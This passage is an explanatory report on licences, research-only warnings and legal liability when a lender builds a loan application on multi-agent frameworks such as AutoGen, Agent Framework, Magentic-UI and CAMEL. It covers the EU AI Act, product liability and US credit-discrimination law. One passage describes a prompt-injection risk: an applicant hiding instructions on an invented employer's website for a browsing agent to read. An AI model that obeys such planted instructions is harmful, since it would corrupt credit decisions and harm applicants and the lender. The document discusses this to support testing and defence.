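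A developer could infer from these documents that they were allowed to sell a product built on AutoGen, but that AutoGen's makers hadn't established that such a product would be safe. The documents didn't imply that running the recommended tests would make Microsoft responsible for the result.

The permission also continues after the maker stops developing the software. The README for *AutoGen* describes the project as community-managed, with limited responses to questions. The lender may keep using and repairing AutoGen, but nobody has promised to fix any security flaws found later.

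Microsoft labels the successor, Agent Framework, "Production" in its catalogue. Microsoft (2026) announced version 1.0 in April as ready for production, with stable programming interfaces and long-term support. The framework's intended uses include business applications with several specialised agents. Its code also has an MIT licence, so the change of label gives developers little new permission.

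The "production" label describes the software's stability. A developer can reasonably expect that a hand-off written for version 1.0 will keep working after an update, but not that the intake agent will read payslips correctly. The label also doesn't cover the whole package. In April, the visual debugger and the connection to Microsoft's evaluation tools were still previews that might change.

In the framework's documentation, Microsoft tells developers to add their own safeguards, such as content filters, and to make sure their applications are reliable and secure. It says they use outside servers, agents and code, and models that Azure doesn't sell directly, at their own risk. If the lender's address-lookup tool runs on another company's server, the lender has to find out what that company does with the addresses. Microsoft also recommends sending outside services only the data they need.

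The lender's developer therefore has to run the same tests whether the framework is labelled for research or for production. The newer production label mainly reduces the risk that the framework will change or that its bugs will go unfixed.

### Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is a team of agents that browses the web and runs code with a person's help. Microsoft's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* describes it as a research prototype, built on AutoGen and available under the MIT licence.

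Its transparency note gives much more specific warnings than AutoGen's notice. Microsoft doesn't recommend commercial or real-world use without further testing and development. It advises against using the system for high-risk decisions in fields such as finance, and says a person should always supervise it. The code includes an unsupervised mode, but only for running benchmarks. The same document contains a licence that lets anyone use and sell the software.

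Suppose the lender wants an agent to look up applicants' employers online. The licence allows the lender to use Magentic-UI for this. But according to the note, nobody has made a systematic effort to protect systems that use Magentic-UI from hidden instructions on web pages. An applicant could easily put such instructions on a website for an invented employer. This suggests that the developer still has to test how the agent responds to them.

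The note also reports that Magentic-UI withstood attacks of this kind in preliminary tests. It refused, it stopped to ask the user, or its software container blocked the action. Those tests used Microsoft's own scenarios, so they are weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who adapts.

The performance results support the warning about supervision. Magentic-UI, running on GPT-4o without help, completed 30.3% of 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. It completed 51.9% with help from a simulated user who had extra information about each task. Newer models would probably do better, but the developer would have to measure that.

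A label also applies to a particular version. Microsoft's *MagenticLite* is the next generation of Magentic-UI, designed for small models and advertised for "real work" such as filling in expense forms. It keeps the package name magentic_ui, starting from version 0.2.0. A developer who read the transparency note for the original Magentic-UI and then installed the latest package would get a different system with its own note. The catalogue entry, Microsoft's *Magentic-UI*, describes the newer design but keeps the old name and an "Experimental" tag.

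### CAMEL

CAMEL's early documents are harder to interpret. In a README from around version 0.1.0, CAMEL-AI, the group behind the framework, wrote that CAMEL's "intended purpose and licensing" was "solely for research use", but the next line gave the source code an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The datasets had a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, and the group advised using models trained on them only for research.

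AutoGen's notice mentions only intended use, whereas this one also mentions licensing. The sentence may loosely describe the whole project, code and data together, or the group may have meant to restrict the code as well. The first seems more likely, because the README names a standard licence for the code and mentions a non-commercial limit only for the data. But a company that wanted to sell a product built on that version would have been wise to get the group's answer in writing.

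The current CAMEL README's only statement about licensing is that the source code is under Apache 2.0. It no longer includes the research-only sentence, and it promotes business uses such as managing Airbnb listings and analysing documents. A developer can infer that commercial use of the current code is allowed, but the README does not claim that the code is safe or fair enough for lending.

It also still lists the datasets but no longer gives their licence. This omission doesn't permit commercial use, so the lender should assume that the old non-commercial restriction still applies unless the datasets' own pages say otherwise.

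It is unclear whether a non-commercial restriction on data carries over to a model trained on that data. Jewitt and colleagues describe the legal status of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, as uncertain. The lender often couldn't even tell whether a model was trained on such data, because only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models that Jewitt and colleagues found on Hugging Face declared their training datasets.

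### Honest warnings or a way to pass on responsibility

One argument for labels like AutoGen's is that a framework's makers can't fully know how it will be used. In explaining its transparency notes, Microsoft points out that an AI system includes the people who use it, the people it affects and its surroundings, as well as the technology. AutoGen's makers couldn't know that a lender would connect the framework to payslips, or that a tenth of the lender's applicants would be paid fortnightly. The lender knows both, and it also chooses the model, the prompts and the tools.

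Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, describe how this division of work can go wrong. They interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants consistently acknowledged that their systems could do harm, but almost always thought somebody else should deal with it.

One engineer who had built a translation demonstration from existing open-source parts didn't take full responsibility for the framework underneath and placed "the final responsibility" with the client who deployed the service. Another participant, whose work was far from any end user, compared that work to making equipment that makes pipe, which somebody else turns into gun barrels.

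Widder and Nafus link these attitudes to modularity, which means dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they argue that modularity breaks up the knowledge people need to think about ethical problems. At the lender, the framework maker never sees the payslips, the developer doesn't know how the model's maker trained it, and the loan officer knows little about the framework or the model.

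The study had only 27 participants, 26 of them men. It describes how engineers think about responsibility and doesn't measure whether warning labels lead to more harm. Widder and Nafus didn't think the translation engineer was making excuses, and they don't ask everyone to foresee every misuse. They want people to take responsibility from their own position in the supply chain, through closer relationships with their suppliers and the people who use their work.

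*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another and poor records make it hard to find the failure. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists divisions between organisations among the conditions that make accountability impossible. "Impossible" is too strong for the lender. If it keeps full transcripts, it can trace a wrong refusal to the intake agent, even if it can't explain why the model misread the payslip.

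*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a middle position in which the company that uses the AI remains the main responsible party, but suppliers also bear responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. According to the paper, a company may not know the risks in the AI it buys because the supplier keeps them confidential, because the supplier does not know about them either, or because they appear only when several parts work together. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider how a system is released when allocating responsibility.

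Only the lender's developer could test the combination of parts that led to the care worker's refusal, so a framework maker's label can fairly leave that test to the developer. It is much less fair for a maker who knows of a weakness to write only that developers should check for safety issues, because every developer then has to rediscover the weakness.

A good label tells developers what the maker knows about the system. Magentic-UI's note does this fairly well by naming the model and language Microsoft used in testing and the attacks it hadn't systematically defended against. AutoGen's two-sentence notice is much less useful, though the rest of its FAQ lists risks and reports a small test. The *Transparency FAQs* for a Microsoft multi-agent sample application also ask users to run their own evaluation, but point them to guidance on how to do it.

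Some research-only warnings are copied from other projects. The FAQ for os1, another multi-agent framework, repeats AutoGen's notice almost word for word, with the name changed. The warning may still be true, but developers can't tell from it what os1's makers found when they tested their own software.

The lender's developer can ask the framework's makers which features they haven't tested and how they announce security flaws. The developer should also tell them about problems it finds, such as the framework sometimes dropping a field during a hand-off, because reporting these could protect applicants at other companies. This exchange is close to the relationship Widder and Nafus recommend.

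### A licence inventory for the lender

The developer can also record licences in the list of agents, models and tools at the start of the test plan. For each part, the developer adds the exact version, the terms that apply, a dated copy of those terms and the name of the person who checked them. The lender's choice of components below is invented, but the public licences and labels are real.

| Component | Terms | Action |
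|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework 1.0 | MIT | Keep the notices with any copy passed to others, and list the preview features in use |
| AutoGen code left from a prototype | MIT, with no new features planned | Replace it, or make someone responsible for watching for security flaws |
| Text from AutoGen's documentation, copied into a staff manual | CC BY 4.0 | Credit the source, link to the licence and say what changed |
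| A hosted model for the assessor | The supplier's service terms and usage policy | Check whether they allow credit decisions, and whether the supplier stores applicants' data or trains on it |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which sorts applicants' emails | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence and notices |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a possible cheaper replacement | Research licence | Don't put it in the product without a commercial licence |
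| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which searches the lending rules | Apache 2.0 label without the full text | Save the page and ask the publisher to add the missing documents |
| CAMEL's AI Society conversations, considered for training | CC BY-NC 4.0 in the early README, not stated in the current one | Don't use them without written permission |
| An address-lookup service | The supplier's contract | Send only the address, and check how long the supplier keeps it |
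| Customers' old payslips, used in tests | Privacy law and the lender's promises to customers | Get approval from whoever is responsible for privacy |

The two Qwen rows show why swapping models requires a licence check as well as new tests. The smaller model might meet every pass mark and cost less to run, yet leave the lender without permission to use it. The developer should check the licence first, since this takes minutes and could save a week of testing.

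Licence tables in research papers help developers find the licences but are a poor basis for approval. *R2V Agent* (2026) lists the terms for its datasets, models and software and marks each one as suitable for research, which doesn't settle whether a lender may use them. *TabAgent* (2026) describes Meta's Llama licences as permitting non-commercial and small-scale commercial research. But the Llama 3.1 licence allows general commercial use, subject to conditions, and only companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission.

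*TabAgent* also used model weights whose page stated no licence, and its researchers relied on the MIT licence of the accompanying code. That may be reasonable for an academic experiment, but for a product the lender should ask the owner of the weights, because code and weights often have separate licences.

A developer using a collection of datasets needs to check the licence of each one. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) combines datasets for training agents, some under Apache 2.0 and others under Creative Commons licences that require credit or, in at least one case, require adapted versions to carry the same licence. It tells users to verify the current terms and accepts no responsibility for users' breaches. The lender therefore needs a row for each dataset it takes from the collection.

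Software can help maintain the inventory. A bill of materials lists everything in a piece of software and where it came from, and SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for these lists, now have versions for AI. But a program can only report the licence information it finds, and Jewitt and colleagues' results suggest that for most downloaded models it will find little more than a label.

The hosted model's terms need the most frequent checks, because the supplier can change them while the lender is using the model. Jewitt and colleagues cite an argument by Henderson and Lemley that many restrictions in AI terms of use are legally weaker than conditions in a licence. The lender shouldn't rely on that argument, because a supplier that believes a customer has broken its terms can close the account, and applications would then stop at the assessor long before a court ruled.

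## Who is legally responsible when the application causes harm

The MIT licence excludes the framework maker's liability, and the lender accepts that term when it uses the software. The care worker whose payslip the intake agent misread never agreed to it. A contract generally binds only its parties, so the exclusion shouldn't remove any claim the care worker has under other law. But the care worker still needs such a claim, and little law covers some of the mistakes the lender is most likely to make.

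The licence matters more when the lender tries to recover its losses from its suppliers. Suppose a court orders the lender to pay an applicant 5,000. An "as is" licence will usually defeat the lender's claim against the framework maker. A contractor that built the application and promised to cover such losses would have to repay the lender, if it could afford to. Other laws determine whom the applicant can pursue, so contracts mostly affect who bears the cost in the end.

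### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives most duties to providers and deployers, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* defines. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system in the course of its work. In an example from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the developer of a screening tool is the provider and a bank that uses it is the deployer. A company that builds a system for its own use also puts it into service, so a lender that builds its own application is both provider and deployer.

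The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that judge people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) has a section on these credit systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft also covers agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, so the lender can't avoid these duties by pointing out that its intake agent only reads documents.

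A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, and test it before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The lender's signed pass marks are a good start on the testing duty. A deployer must arrange human oversight and keep logs. If it uses the system for credit assessments, it must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

Authorities enforce these duties with fines, and the Act gives the care worker no separate right to compensation. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Claims for compensation therefore depend on product liability, data protection, equal treatment and national law.

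### When the research and open-source exemptions end

The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. The lender's sandbox is exempt because its applicants are invented, but the pilot is not, because it handles real applications. The Act has a separate procedure for real-world tests under an agreed plan.

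A lender that uses a framework labelled as research isn't covered by the AI Act's research exemption, because its purpose is lending. Even researchers may rely on the exemption too readily. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act applies in many more cases than the AI community realises.

The open-source exemption has a similar limit. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless somebody sells them or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. Even if the lender published all its code under the MIT licence, its credit application would still be high-risk.

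### Changing a system's purpose and supplying its parts

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else made. It can put its own name on the system, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A lender that turned a general office assistant into a loan assessor would become the provider by changing its purpose, and the assistant's maker would stop being the provider of that system.

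The original provider would still have to help. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 25 has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

An exception applies if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. AutoGen's notice probably doesn't meet that condition, because it allows downstream use after further evaluation. Magentic-UI's advice against using it for high-risk decisions in finance comes closer, but may not amount to ruling out that use.

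A disclaimer can also fail because of how the maker advertises the product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system would count as high-risk if its examples or marketing promote high-risk uses, even if its terms of service exclude those uses. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

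These rules may not apply to a bare framework like AutoGen. It infers nothing until a developer connects a model, so it is probably a component rather than an AI system. If so, the lender is the provider because it developed the application.

Component suppliers must agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who make tools or components publicly available under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The lender therefore needs an agreement with the supplier of its hosted model, but not with AutoGen's makers. Read literally, the rule would also require one for an openly licensed general-purpose model that the lender downloads.

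### The dates now in force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. For credit assessment and the other uses on the Act's list, the rules now start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products that already need outside safety checks, they start on August 2, 2028. Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so no court has applied it yet. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the Commission was still writing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and substantial modification.

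A lender that releases its application before December 2027 may stay outside the high-risk rules until it makes a significant change to the design. This grace period could be short, because the lender will have to install another model when the supplier retires the version in use, and nobody has ruled on whether that is a significant design change. The amendment's introduction also seems stricter than its text, since it says the grace period lasts only while the design "remains unchanged".

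### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof that they were careless. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly includes software. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, lists stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products the directive covers. The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Courts have therefore not yet interpreted them, and products released earlier stay under the 1985 law.

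The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation, according to the directive's recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for the software's defects. If a volunteer's code library makes a medical device dangerous, the patient can claim against the device's manufacturer but not the volunteer.

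The law is less clear when a large company gives a framework away. Publishing code in an open repository isn't commercial in itself, but charging for it is, and supplying it in exchange for personal data can be. Microsoft charges nothing for Agent Framework, but it sells cloud services that developers can use with it. A court would have to decide whether those sales make the framework part of a commercial activity.

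Where the directive applies, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. Warnings have limited effect too, because a warning alone doesn't make a defective product safe. If both the final product and a component are defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either manufacturer, which can then seek a contribution from the other. Contracts can affect this second claim. For example, a very small software company can agree with its customer that the customer won't seek a contribution from it.

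The directive gives the lender's applicants very little, because it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. Under the directive's recitals, purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability on their own. A wrong refusal normally causes financial loss, and leaking a bank statement infringes privacy without destroying or corrupting the data. The directive would matter far more for the hospital agents that adjust drug doses.

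EU directives require member states to provide a remedy for discrimination based on sex or ethnic origin in services such as lending. They also shift the burden of proof to the lender once the applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination. No equivalent directive covers age discrimination in lending, so an older applicant depends on national law.

Since November 20, 2026, the EU's new consumer credit rules have also allowed applicants assessed by automated processing to ask for an explanation and a human review. The review is probably the care worker's best remedy, because a loan officer who opened the payslip could correct the mistake within minutes.

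### Credit discrimination in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. Applicants can sue for their actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each, with a separate limit for class actions. Regulation B, which implements the Act, defines a creditor as someone who regularly participates in credit decisions, which includes the lender.

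The two kinds of bias in the lender's tests raise different legal issues. The assessor treated otherwise identical applicants differently when the application had a woman's name on it. This is disparate treatment, which is illegal under the official commentary on Regulation B whether or not anyone consciously intended to discriminate. The lender would therefore find it hard to defend itself by arguing that a model has no intentions.

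Misreading fortnightly payslips is closer to disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another. The legal basis for a disparate impact claim is much weaker. The Supreme Court accepted such claims in housing in 2015 but hasn't decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, has moved to remove these claims from the regulation, starting with a proposal in November 2025. State law may still allow them.

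In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million after the state's attorney general alleged, among other things, that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Because this was a settlement, no court ruled on the allegations.

A lender that refuses credit also has to give specific reasons and describe them accurately. The care worker's letter might satisfy this rule if it said that the income was too low for the loan, even if the lender had the wrong income figure, because that was the factor it actually considered.

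### When the company that supplied the software can be liable

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that employers rejected more than 100 of his job applications because Workday's screening tools discriminate. Mobley is Black, is over 40, and has anxiety and depression. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024, the court refused to dismiss the claim that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent. It found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of a traditional hiring task, rejecting candidates, to Workday's software. The court contrasted this with a tool like a spreadsheet, which doesn't take over that task. It rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025, it allowed Mobley to pursue the age discrimination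 claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over.

Both rulings concern whether the case could proceed and in what form, and neither found that Workday's software had discriminated. They also rest on employment laws that expressly include an employer's agents, while the credit Act's definition of a creditor does not expressly include a creditor's agents.

The reasoning still suggests a legal risk for companies that sell finished decision systems. If an outside company supplied the lender's assessor and chose its rules, an applicant could argue that the company participates in credit decisions. That argument would be much weaker against a framework maker, because a framework resembles the spreadsheet.

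The EU's highest court ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if lenders rely heavily on it. An outside supplier therefore can't assume that only the lender counts as the decision-maker.

### Blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The lender therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody told the assessor to mistreat women. But the applicant would still have to prove the claim, and the lender could still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it wasn't foreseeable or blame another company.

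A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is a ruling on the merits, unlike the *Mobley* decisions described so far.

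In 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law with duties for developers and deployers of systems that make important decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The state postponed the law to June 30, 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which applies from January 1, 2027. The new law mainly requires that people be told about automated decisions and be able to correct wrong data and ask for human review. The attorney general enforces it, so it doesn't give a refused applicant a new way to sue.

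### Ignoring a maker's warning

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed a duty. A maker's warning can help prove that the danger was foreseeable. If the lender built its application on AutoGen, skipped the tests the notice calls for and leaked an applicant's bank statement, the applicant's lawyer would probably show the notice to the court.

There seems to be no published ruling on whether it is negligent to put an AI framework labelled for research into production. A rough comparison is medicine, where doctors may lawfully prescribe drugs in ways the manufacturer doesn't recommend. In *Mulder v. Parke Davis* (1970), Minnesota's highest court held that departing from the manufacturer's recommended dose could be enough to require an explanation from the doctor. Many other courts treat the manufacturer's instructions as one piece of evidence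 among several.

Under either approach, the lender's reasons matter more than the label. A lender that evaluated its application thoroughly has followed AutoGen's notice, but one that ignored the notice could still win if the harm was unrelated to the missing tests.

Judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

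*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that running payslips through the whole chain would cost the lender 30,000. Without those tests, it wrongly refuses 40 people a month, and each pays an extra 200 in interest elsewhere. The expected loss is 40 × 12 × 200 = 96,000 a year, so skipping the tests looks careless. Courts rarely have numbers this neat, but the comparison explains why "nobody else tests for this" is a poor defence when a test is cheap.

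The main obstacle for the care worker is that carelessness creates liability only where there is a duty of care. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), California's Supreme Court held that a lender owed a borrower no general duty in negligence to handle loan modification applications carefully, where the loss was purely financial. A court might treat a new application differently, but under the same reasoning an applicant could prove every fact about the misread payslip and still lose.

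### How the test record helps or hurts

A test record is good evidence that the lender took care, especially if the pass marks were set before the results were known. It is also evidence of what the lender knew. If the lender had released the version whose tests showed that women waited longer for decisions, those test results would be some of the strongest evidence against it.

Without test records, the lender can't show that it tested, and a court may penalise it for destroying documents after the lender expects a claim. Under the new product liability directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible, and it will presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

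Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives creditors a limited privilege over the results of voluntary bias tests designed to check compliance with the Act. Applicants and agencies can't use privileged results to prove discrimination under the Act. The test has to produce information that isn't available from loan files. Matched pairs of invented applicants appear to meet this condition, but an analysis of past loans doesn't. If a test shows that a violation probably occurred, the creditor keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action. It also loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence, so it should get legal advice before starting the tests.

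In US federal courts, claimants generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence. The lender therefore has no good legal reason to leave a known fault in place while a dispute continues.

### Three cases at the lender

The table shows the main claims in three cases. An outside developer appears because the lender might have hired one to build the application.

| Case | Who may answer to whom | Possible ground |
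|---|---|---|
| Biased refusal | Lender to applicant | Credit-discrimination law in the US, equal-treatment law in the EU |
| | Outside developer to applicant | Participation in the credit decision, which is unsettled |
| | Outside developer to lender | Their contract |
| Data leak from a framework flaw | Lender to applicant | Data protection law in the EU, state privacy law or negligence in the US |
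| | Framework maker to applicant | Negligence, which is untested for open-source frameworks |
| | Framework maker to lender | Usually nothing, because of the licence |
| Research-labelled component | Lender to applicant | Whatever law covers the harm, with the label as evidence |
| | Outside developer to lender | Contract or professional negligence, if it hid the label |

In the biased refusal, a woman who meets the lending rules learns that the lender approved a man with the same finances. She has a strong claim if changing the applicant's name changed the assessor's decisions. The lender owes her a duty that it can't pass on to the model's supplier, although it could claim against an outside developer that had promised to test for bias. If the lender refused her because she is paid fortnightly, her claim in the US is much less certain. In Europe, she could argue that misreading her payslips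 was indirect discrimination, and the lender would have to justify the practice.

Suppose the data leak happens because a flaw in the framework mixes up two applicants' sessions, and the letter agent sends one of them the other's bank statement. Under EU data protection law, the lender has to compensate the applicant whose statement was sent for any resulting damage, unless it proves it was not responsible in any way. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, and that the organisation holding the data has to prove its security was adequate. The lender is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the framework, because a simple program in the mail service would have stopped the letter.

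The framework's maker never handled the applicant's data, so those rules probably don't apply to it. The answer would be different if it ran the framework as a hosted service and processed the data for the lender. In California, the applicant may be able to claim a fixed sum, originally between $100 and $750, if the disclosure resulted from a failure to maintain reasonable security. If the maker had published a fix three months earlier and the lender hadn't installed it, the lender's position would be much worse in either place.

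In the third case, the lender uses Magentic-UI to check applicants' employers. The agent fails to find a small bakery's website and reports that the employer doesn't exist, so the lender refuses a loan to a baker who qualifies. The research label doesn't give the baker a legal claim, since the licence permits this use. But it makes it harder for the lender to argue that the mistake was unforeseeable, because Microsoft had warned against this kind of use.

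In the US, the baker would face the same problem as the care worker, because the loss is financial, there is no sign of discrimination, and there may be no duty of care. In the EU, the baker could ask for a human review and claim under data protection law for any damage caused by the false record. The lender would be unlikely to recover its costs from Microsoft. It would have a much better claim against an outside developer who chose Magentic-UI and never mentioned the warning.
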